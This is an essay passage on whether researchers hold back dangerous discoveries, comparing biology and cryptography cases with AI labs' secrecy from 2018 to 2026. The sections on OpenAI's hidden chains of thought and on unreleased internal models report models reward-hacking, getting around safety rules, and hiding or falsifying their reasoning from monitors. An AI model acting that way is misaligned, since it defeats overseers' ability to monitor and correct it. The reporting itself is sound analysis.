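In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss mirror life, and many participants at a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar signed an appeal against building it. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Researchers continued to disagree about where the restrictions should begin. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some tools for making them would also make it easier to build a mirror cell.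 When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it cited mirror life among the threats and noted that there was still no international plan for dealing with it.

This restraint has required little sacrifice so far. None of the scientists could yet make a mirror cell, and nobody was waiting to buy one, so it is hard to know how many would hold back if a mirror cell were a year away.

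### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that in principle they did not need to. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use it to encode a message, but decoding the message requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. A few weeks later another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

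None of the three was free to publish. They kept quiet because all such work at GCHQ was secret, not because they feared the discovery. In a 1987 history, Ellis explained that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible. GCHQ made little use of the idea in those years, partly because computers were too slow.

Outsiders soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, along with a method of agreeing on keys like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks, and it became known as RSA after their initials. Outsiders had taken almost seven years to match Ellis's proof and about three and a half to match Cocks's method. GCHQ still said nothing until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.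 According to the journalist Steven Levy, Diffie once visited Ellis to ask about the rumours, and Ellis would say only that outsiders had done a lot more with the idea.

The outsiders were aware of the reasons for secrecy. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break export law. He said he was writing as a private citizen. Hellman went ahead with a conference talk. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held up copies of the RSA paper for some months while lawyers considered the matter, then sent them out.

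Strong public encryption threatened agencies that read other people's messages, but it protected everybody else. The academics and the agencies agreed about what the mathematics could do but disagreed about whether it was dangerous, because they wanted different things from it.

### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic published one set of cryptographic results and withheld another within a few days. The published set concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so standards bodies have been replacing it with "post-quantum" systems, and the leading ones are based on lattices. Anthropic showed its results to several independent cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication.

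Their group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explained why publishing was reasonable. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic had found a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which consist of *k* components, each of size *n*. Leaving out less important factors, the attack takes about

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, this rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the American standards do the reverse, keeping *n* at 256 and raising *k* for extra security. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions this way. CIRG expects the attack to improve, so publishing it carried some risk, but nobody could use it at the time.

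The unpublished findings were more serious. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum systems faster.

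The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. He declined to identify the algorithms. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why it was still secret (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

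On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not say in the statement whether both had found the same weaknesses, but even similar ones would mean that two groups had reached the secret within months of each other.

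#### Whether the companies chose to hold back

The companies say they decided to withhold in close consultation with the government. Press reports suggest that the government also wanted them to pause the research itself. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three did.

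Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's AI cryptography work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to get a first look at important findings. But Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause.

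If the Reuters account is right, the companies stopped research that they also defended. In a joint statement, they argue that testing encryption gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports care over what researchers disclose but opposes slowing discovery, which is the opposite of the position that biologists took in 1974.

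#### What the warning gave away

The companies and the government had kept the matter quiet since the summer. They had to break their silence to protect the public, because thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption and few will hurry without a reason. The authorities tried to show why it was urgent without revealing the method.

Outsiders began to narrow down the problem anyway. In its guidance, the NSA listed several common encryption methods to remove, though it did not say that anyone had weakened them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and wrote that he could not share all the details. But in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told readers to assume the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", which covers much of the encryption on the web. A rival laboratory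 that reads this learns roughly where to look and that AI can find something there.

The public learned too little to judge the danger. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with rumours, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm those fears.

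But the secrecy gives organizations time to change their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, while Britain's target for the most important systems is the end of 2030. Until then, each month that nobody else finds or steals the method helps. Publishing it after the switch could still do harm, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages that they hope to read later. The companies may therefore have reason to keep the method secret long after the upgrade.

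### The cases compared

| Case | Who saw a danger | What they held back | Was the choice free? | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack first, then Berg and other biologists | Two types of experiment | Yes | July 1974 to February 1975 | Most work resumed under safety rules |
| H5N1 influenza | Fouchier, and government advisers who feared misuse | Details of two papers; later, the experiments | Partly, under government pressure | Papers: about six months; experiments: one year | Journals published both papers in full and work resumed |
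| Mirror life | Scientists from several fields, including some who had worked towards it | Building mirror organisms | Yes | Since 2024 | It continues, with no international plan as of January 2026 |
| Public-key encryption | Nobody feared it as such; GCHQ kept its work secret by rule | The whole discovery | No | 1970 to 1997 | Outsiders found it in 1976 and 1977 |
| Encryption weaknesses of 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA | The methods and, reportedly, further research | Partly, in consultation with the government | Since about summer 2026 | It continues |

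In all three biological cases, researchers showed restraint and argued openly. Only the cryptographers of 2026 appear to have shown restraint and kept quiet, and they partly broke their silence within months. GCHQ's staff kept their discovery secret but did not show restraint, since nothing suggests they would have declined to use it if it had been practical.

A scientist acting alone can keep a method secret, at least for a while, but preventing an experiment requires open argument, because everyone else able to do it has to be persuaded not to, and that can't be done without telling them what it is. Berg could postpone his own experiment after a telephone call, but he needed a letter in *Science* to reach laboratories he had never heard of.

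But these five cases probably exaggerate the pattern, because a scientist who quietly abandons a dangerous idea leaves nothing for historians to find. Berg's 1971 decision is well known largely because he later led a public campaign, and some of his contemporaries may have dropped experiments without telling anyone. Open argument is common among the known cases of restraint, but those cases give little indication of how many others there are.

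### Which conditions would hold for AGI

Restraint was easier to organise when few groups could do the work. Kawaoka, Fouchier and the other 37 signatories included most of the leading researchers in their specialty, and three companies seem to account for most of the paused code-breaking research. AGI partly meets this condition, because only a few companies can afford the computing power to train the most capable models. But if AGI turned out to rest on an idea that needed much less computing power, many more groups could use it. Even now, the companies warn in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

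Shared norms helped the biologists, who were used to safety rules for handling dangerous organisms and could examine specific ways an experiment might go wrong. For example, an immunologist can test, without building a mirror bacterium, whether a particular immune defence recognises mirror-image molecules. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether AGI would be dangerous at all, and they cannot settle with a small experiment how a system much more capable than people would behave.

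Most of the biologists also depended on public funders. The NIH could turn Asilomar's recommendations into conditions on grants, and the American government could still stop the flu experiments after the voluntary pause ended. Frontier AI laboratories get their money from investors and customers, who have not generally asked them to slow down. The NSA evidently has some influence over the laboratories, but Reuters could not tell whether the agency's proposed restrictions would become formal rules or how anyone would enforce them.

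AGI differs most from these cases in its commercial reward. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, and biotechnology had barely begun when Berg asked for a moratorium. A company also gains little from breaking encryption that its own systems and customers rely on. The cryptography pause of 2026 is therefore a weak guide to how the same companies would treat AGI, which they expect to be enormously valuable. According to a photograph caption in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, less than three weeks before the joint statement. Shareholders who can tolerate a delay in code-breaking research may be less willing to accept one in pursuing the company's main purpose.

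In the successful cases, scientists also gave up only a narrow part of their work. The 1974 letter covered two types of experiment, and the article on mirror life did not propose restricting research on mirror-image molecules. Cryptographers can replace a weak system with a stronger one. But a laboratory founded to build AGI would have to give up the project it exists to complete. It could still agree to stop at some level of capability, or to avoid a particular method, but its researchers would have to agree on where the danger starts while competitors worked just short of the same limit.

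## What AI researchers and laboratories have withheld, 2018 to 2026

An AI laboratory can withhold a method, a trained model or the fact that it has a result. Someone with only the trained model can use it without knowing how to make another. The claim is mainly about methods, but when laboratories have withheld something for fear of harm, it has usually been a model. They have kept methods secret mostly to protect their business, and the clearest exception is a small nonprofit.

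### MIRI's private research

In 2018 MIRI decided that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was then looking for a foundation for optimization other than gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network. It wanted one that was as widely applicable but much easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal. If the work had succeeded, it might have supplied part of the foundations of AGI, so MIRI is a fairer test of the claim than most AI companies.

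Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The trouble is that nobody can easily predict what a clearer idea will lead to. He offered two comparisons:

- **Interval arithmetic** calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so that a programmer knows how large the error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible.
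- **Probability theory** can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. If MIRI's results were like this, publishing them might help people build AGI before anyone could make it safe.

MIRI couldn't tell which kind it would find, so Soares favoured delay, possibly a very long one. He thought the risk mattered less if AGI was close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people built AGI. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that would be safe only if AGI was close.

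Much of Soares's case for secrecy was about working faster. Researchers who worried that an idea might be dangerous tended to avoid thinking about it, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only before sharing it more widely. Soares also thought outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

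This supports the claim less than it first appears to. MIRI's leaders already believed AGI was dangerous before they started this research. They kept the research private because they did not know whether their discoveries would be dangerous, whereas the claim is that researchers fall silent because they understand how to build AGI. They also hoped secrecy would speed up the work. In the terms used here, MIRI withheld its findings but did not hold back from looking for more.

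Soares expected the secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors what they were paying for. Researchers elsewhere could not build on its insights, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. He also recognized that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely somebody else was to spend time rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own research on balance.

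Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the main private project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to focus mainly on it, partly because it was moving too slowly. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to different experiments. Money does not seem to have been the problem, since MIRI had received more than $6 million from donors and felt able to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

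Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, because the problem was so hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy. It may have contributed, since outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory, but a project this ambitious could easily have failed in the open too. Without seeing the work, outsiders can't tell why it failed, and anyone attempting something similar can't learn much from the failure.

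MIRI published some research during these years, including a new mathematical description of agents and a theory of how to reason when none of the hypotheses one has considered is true. It warned readers that this work was not representative of its unpublished research.

The institute then turned to public campaigning. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone and that plenty of other people were already doing outreach. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. It had about seven people in communications and another team working on how governments could halt that race, but supported only a small amount of its own technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and the institute had published a draft international agreement.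 It was still campaigning in October 2026, when it updated a public memo on the Chinese government's willingness to cooperate on AI.

Secrecy made sense while MIRI hoped to solve the technical problem itself. Once it lost that hope, it needed governments to stop everyone else, and it could not persuade them without explaining the danger, though it could do so without publishing its technical ideas. So the AI researchers who had come closest to the silence that the claim predicts became some of the most outspoken in the field, but mostly about the danger rather than how to build anything.

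### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper describing the model but released only the smallest of four versions, without the training data. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the decision, OpenAI said it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media.

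After the smallest version of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model with 1.5 billion. The staged release took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI hoped the delay would give it time to test the model for bias and give everyone else time to prepare for misuse and get used to such models, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains. By the time it released the largest version, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse.

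Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that some AI researchers welcomed the discussion started by withholding the model, while many prominent researchers were openly critical. One critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to different beliefs about whether misuse is a bigger risk than letting a few rich groups control AI, whether restricting a release would stop a determined group from building the same thing, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. If they are, it may be worth practising caution on a harmless model. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the best defence of OpenAI's decision is that it was useful practice.

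OpenAI had rehearsed withholding a model, but it continued to publish its methods. In 2020 it described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, in what *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls a large research paper. Publishing methods while withholding models made sense if the fear was fake news, since a forger needs the finished model. But these priorities were backwards for anyone who feared spreading the foundations of AGI, as were those of the researchers surveyed in 2019.

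A staged release also works only if the developer can keep control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model twelve days after the service opened.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI reversed its approach in March 2023, selling access to GPT-4 but keeping its methods secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages but contains no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

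*OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023) reports Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that the secrecy was primarily due to "a competitive environment", and that limiting information for safety's sake would become important as models grew more capable. He also told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

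Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness when he and others founded it. He argued that if AGI is going to be unbelievably potent, it makes no sense to give it away. He favoured secrecy because of how powerful he expected AGI to be, which fits part of the claim. But he did not favour restraint, since OpenAI was selling its most capable model to the public at the time and he thought its safeguards were good enough to justify that.

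Legal risk may have been a third motive. AI companies were already facing lawsuits over copyrighted work in their training data, and Vincent asked whether that was one reason OpenAI would not describe its training data. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it kept the number of parameters secret. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material, Sutskever didn't answer.

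Critics argued that the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people could not judge where the model would fail without knowing what it had learned from. He compared it to a self-driving car, which he would not trust if it had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who ran another AI company, accepted that OpenAI had a right to protect its business but wondered how outside researchers could suggest fixes. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI would learn more if more people studied its models, and the company gave some academics access.

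OpenAI has since become harder to follow. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* describes the documentation of its later models as a fragmented mixture of safety documents, launch posts and product pages. Outside researchers can see that a new model is better but often can't tell whether OpenAI improved the training method, spent more on training or chose better data. Knowing the cause would help them judge how close the laboratory is to AGI.

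### Tighter publication rules

Other companies also became more secretive after ChatGPT. They had recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. By February 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that cited seven current and former research scientists. According to the report, DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that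 competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

One current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the network design that Google published in 2017 and OpenAI used for its GPT models. The scientists described a company trying to protect its commercial lead, and nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepMind regretted publishing the transformer because it was dangerous.

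DeepMind also withheld findings that could have served as warnings. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, these included work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models and results that showed Google's own models performing poorly. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who ran the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, worried that under the new rules DeepMind would less readily release useful science like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

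The trend extended beyond these companies. Stanford University (2025) reported that AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a significant fall from the year before. The index covers what companies disclose about training data, environmental impact and other topics. Companies have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose such information, and describing how much energy a model uses would do little to help anyone build AGI.

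### Why mixed motives make this weak evidence

Suppose a company would keep a profitable method secret nine times out of ten for business reasons alone. Even if fear made it keep the method secret every time, its behaviour would change in only one case out of ten. Outsiders who see the company hide a method would therefore learn very little about whether it is afraid, even when it sincerely mentions safety.

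What a company withholds says more, because different fears call for different precautions.

| What the laboratory fears | Its method | Its trained model | Its next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will copy its work | Keeps it secret | Sells access | Builds it as fast as it can |
| People will misuse the model | May publish it, if few people could use it | Delays or restricts it | Builds it, with safeguards |
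| The method will lead to an AGI nobody can control | Keeps it secret | Keeps it private or does not train it | Slows down or stops |

Of the cases so far, GPT-2 fits the fear of misuse. GPT-4 best fits competition, as Sutskever more or less admitted, though selling access to the model instead of releasing it also let OpenAI watch for abuse. DeepMind's rules also fit competition. MIRI comes closest to the last row, but it had no profitable models to give up.

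Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. A laboratory might fear an uncontrollable AGI and still build quickly because it expects a rival to do worse, as several founders did. To outsiders, it would look much like a laboratory that cared only about money. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories could cite the risk of misuse "as an excuse" for keeping advances to themselves, and they wanted outside institutions to oversee such decisions. In 2023, Whittlestone told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good but that individual companies should not be making these decisions.

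A decision that costs the company revenue would be better evidence. Hiding a method usually protects revenue, whereas delaying a finished product or declining to train a stronger model gives some up. Motives hardly matter for the claim's last step, though, because a method hidden out of greed is just as hard for others to copy.

### "An Alien Mind"

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay dated 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes what it was like to discover something close to a foundation of AGI. The results of RLSlow, a project OpenAI was running in mid-2023, gave him confidence that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before answering.

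Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office. He writes that they were trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves within their lifetimes, and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this." He says they weren't thinking about the benchmark scores, or about products or the science the technology would make possible.

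In this case, a technical result changed how researchers felt about the future, much as the claim's first step suggests. But they responded by thinking about how to tell people, and then they built the technology. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It said publicly that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, but it did not publish the full method. Other laboratories had similar models within months.

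OpenAI kept the result to itself for more than a year. Pachocki doesn't say that fear was the reason, and the time it takes to turn a research result into a product could explain most of the gap. He was also writing three years later, in an essay arguing for caution, so he had reason to remember the sobering part of the night. His account is still unusually useful because he made the discovery himself and what he describes does not support the idea that people who make such discoveries stop.

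OpenAI also hid the chains of thought from users, and here Pachocki gives safety as the main reason. OpenAI rewards a reasoning model for its final answers and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to conceal bad intentions in its reasoning, and researchers can read it to look for them. If customers could see the reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to train it to look acceptable, which might make it less reliable evidence of the model's intentions. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's model.

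OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy here is that it protected a tool for monitoring its models, not that the knowledge was dangerous. The argument is plausible, but hiding the reasoning also helped the business. Pachocki's ranking of the two motives is harder to trust than Sutskever's in 2023, because Sutskever admitted to the commercial one. Pachocki also acknowledges that OpenAI can rely on the tool less and less, partly because its newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

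#### A promise to hold back

Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is a promise to restrain its scaling rather than to keep research secret. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and that auditors, governments or international bodies will eventually enforce those standards.

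Pachocki does not say what would trigger the promise, so OpenAI could keep scaling for a long time without breaking it. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* says in its headline that the plan "needs specifics", and notes that the essay appeared only days after OpenAI launched its new model, Astra, with confident claims about its alignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the warning as odd coming from the head of research at "the company shipping fastest". But Pachocki had already signed the July open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, so the essay was not a sudden change of view.

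OpenAI has directed its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of creating their successors. Pachocki says the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he does not think the field should collectively choose to greatly accelerate this research. The two statements are consistent if he believes that others will go ahead anyway, but then his understanding of the danger affects what he asks of everyone more than it affects what his own company does.

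He also offers a reason to continue that does not depend on winning, which is that people will need much smarter models to defend against other dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers break in. He thinks this is the best argument for training such models quickly, but warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

In *An Alien Mind*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the warning but focused on a detail about mathematics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but that it gives priority to self-improvement and to automating alignment research. Mowshowitz takes this to show that laboratories can choose which abilities to develop, and that competition pushes OpenAI towards one of the more dangerous ones. If he is right, a worried laboratory has options between stopping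 and going as fast as it can, such as putting its effort into mathematics or medicine.

Citing another post that OpenAI published with the essay, Fortune (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release systems. When its AI agents succeeded at research tasks that took them four to eight hours, a person had usually had to step in at least once. OpenAI was therefore still some way from fully automating its research, and its people could still change direction.

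OpenAI has endorsed part of Pachocki's position in a policy statement that cites the essay. The company says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its models improve more slowly as a result. This commits OpenAI to arguing for limits, which is easier than adopting one alone.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

By November 2026, employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to release their newest models, and even whether to train more. In an Axios story about this debate, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released.

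Mills's sources described two main problems. The companies train models by rewarding success, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for whoever is watching. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

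Some employees thought the problems were fixable. Of the others, only those who wanted to stop training new models were asking for real restraint, because a company that keeps a model for internal use can still use it to do research and build the next one.

Internal use would not keep the results secret either. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. The proof came from an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped to prove hundreds of other results. The companies have withheld the models and the methods but publicized that both exist, so rivals know how much such models can do even though they can't use them.

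A model kept inside the laboratory can still harm people outside it. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, which was OpenAI's worry about GPT-2, but does much less to prevent harm from a model that escapes its developers' control. It also leaves only a few companies with the most powerful AI.

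OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that its responsibility began in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and noted that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

The delay in training is the best evidence of restraint that Anthropic or OpenAI mentioned, because a company racing to build better models gives something up when it starts training later. But the training was only postponed, and Anthropic cited the delay while answering criticism. OpenAI's requirements concern releases, so they might not slow its training.

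The employees' views are harder to interpret because Mills's sources were anonymous and she does not say how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Some employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. If they were right, the people who see the danger most clearly may not be the ones who decide whether to build AGI, and even a strong link between understanding and caution would do little to stop a company from building it.

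## Whether silence is the right response to a dangerous insight

Suppose a researcher finds a method that could lead to AGI, but fears it and does not want to build it. The claim's third step is that this person will keep quiet. But they could also tell a few trusted people, warn the public without describing the method, or publish it so that others can prepare.

Silence protects the method best, since nobody can leak or copy what only one person knows. It also keeps the other choices open because, unlike publication, it can be reversed. But nobody can tell the researcher that the method has a flaw, or that the danger is smaller or larger than it looks. Silence also keeps others from preparing, so if a less careful group finds the same method two years later, everyone else has lost two years of warning.

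Telling a few people about the method brings criticism and perhaps help in making it safe. Paul Berg postponed his virus experiment in 1971 after someone outside his laboratory heard about it and objected. But the people told could leak the method. If each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent.

A public warning that keeps the method secret gives governments and other researchers time to act. But rivals learn from it that there is something to find, and readers can't check it. The biologists who warned about mirror life could explain their reasons at length because the idea was already public. A researcher with a secret route to AGI would have to ask people to take the danger on trust. If the researcher published everything, anyone could check the method and start work on precautions, but they could also use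 it to start building AGI.

### The advice to publish nothing

In a 2024 LessWrong post asking people to stop publishing AI research, Leake recommends keeping almost all ideas about AI out of public view, not only a discovery as large as how to build AGI. This includes interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model.

Leake argues that a finding is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than capabilities, and that almost none do. There are more capabilities researchers and they have more money, so they can do more with a public idea. Aligned designs are also fragile, so a developer who gets a few details wrong ends up with a dangerous system. Leake adds that alignment researchers may be better on average at working out what they need. If so, they are more likely to have had the idea already, and publishing it mostly informs capabilities researchers.

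Leake argues that even a single post matters, because the risk of disaster depends on many small contributions. A thousand posts that each brought AGI forward by a day would together bring it forward by almost three years. But small benefits add up too. If each post also saved alignment researchers two days, the thousand posts would be a net gain by Leake's own standard. The argument therefore depends on the premise that findings usually help capabilities more than alignment, which Leake supports with reasoning but no measurements.

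Leake grants that alignment research would be harder if researchers could not discuss it publicly, but thinks they could still succeed. Ideally, Leake would have them share ideas privately with others they trust. No system for doing so existed, so Leake advised keeping ideas to oneself, and no longer thinking about AI if keeping quiet proved too difficult.

One commenter called such silence undignified, arguing that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilization's best people can't do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy." The commenter had been studying the basics of deep learning and writing posts about them, and expected readers to make better decisions about the technology if they understood it better. Someone else replied that the posts did more harm than good and that the commenter should discuss the work only in private messages.

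Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to advance AI capabilities. He argued that researchers see too many ideas to take most of them seriously, and that each already has a favourite plan for reaching AGI. He thought high-level ideas matter little compared with knowing which ones are correct. Gao also worried that people who are afraid to talk about capabilities become afraid to think about them. MIRI's researchers, however, had reported thinking more freely once they knew nothing would leave the group. The damage may therefore come less from secrecy itself than from having nobody to talk to.

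Another commenter pointed out that people who are too scared to test an insight may keep overestimating it. Deep learning has a long history of ideas that seemed brilliant but turned out to be useless. A researcher who stays silent might spend years guarding a method that doesn't work.

These replies are persuasive against a rule that covers nearly everything, but weaker against silence about a real foundation of AGI. A researcher who has tested a method and seen it work knows which idea is correct, and that is the knowledge Gao considers valuable. The commenter who described the useless ideas also agreed that anyone who finds a real improvement in training, and confirms it by experiment, should reconsider publishing it.

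Leake's advice also requires someone to decide which researchers to trust. A defender of Leake's position described good alignment researchers as people who are careful about the long-term effects of their work. The first commenter replied that it is hard to draw this boundary in a principled way that isn't self-serving. Some people advance capabilities because they want to build music generators or better models of how primates see, not because they want to end the world. The commenter asked whether Alan Turing should have kept his work to himself too.

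Nobody could use the defender's description to recognize careful people, and the founders of several leading laboratories would have applied it to themselves. An outside body could choose the people instead, as the committee that screened American uranium papers in 1940 did. But the physicists on that committee had an obvious enemy to exclude, whereas AI researchers disagree about who the dangerous people are.

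### Who gains from publication

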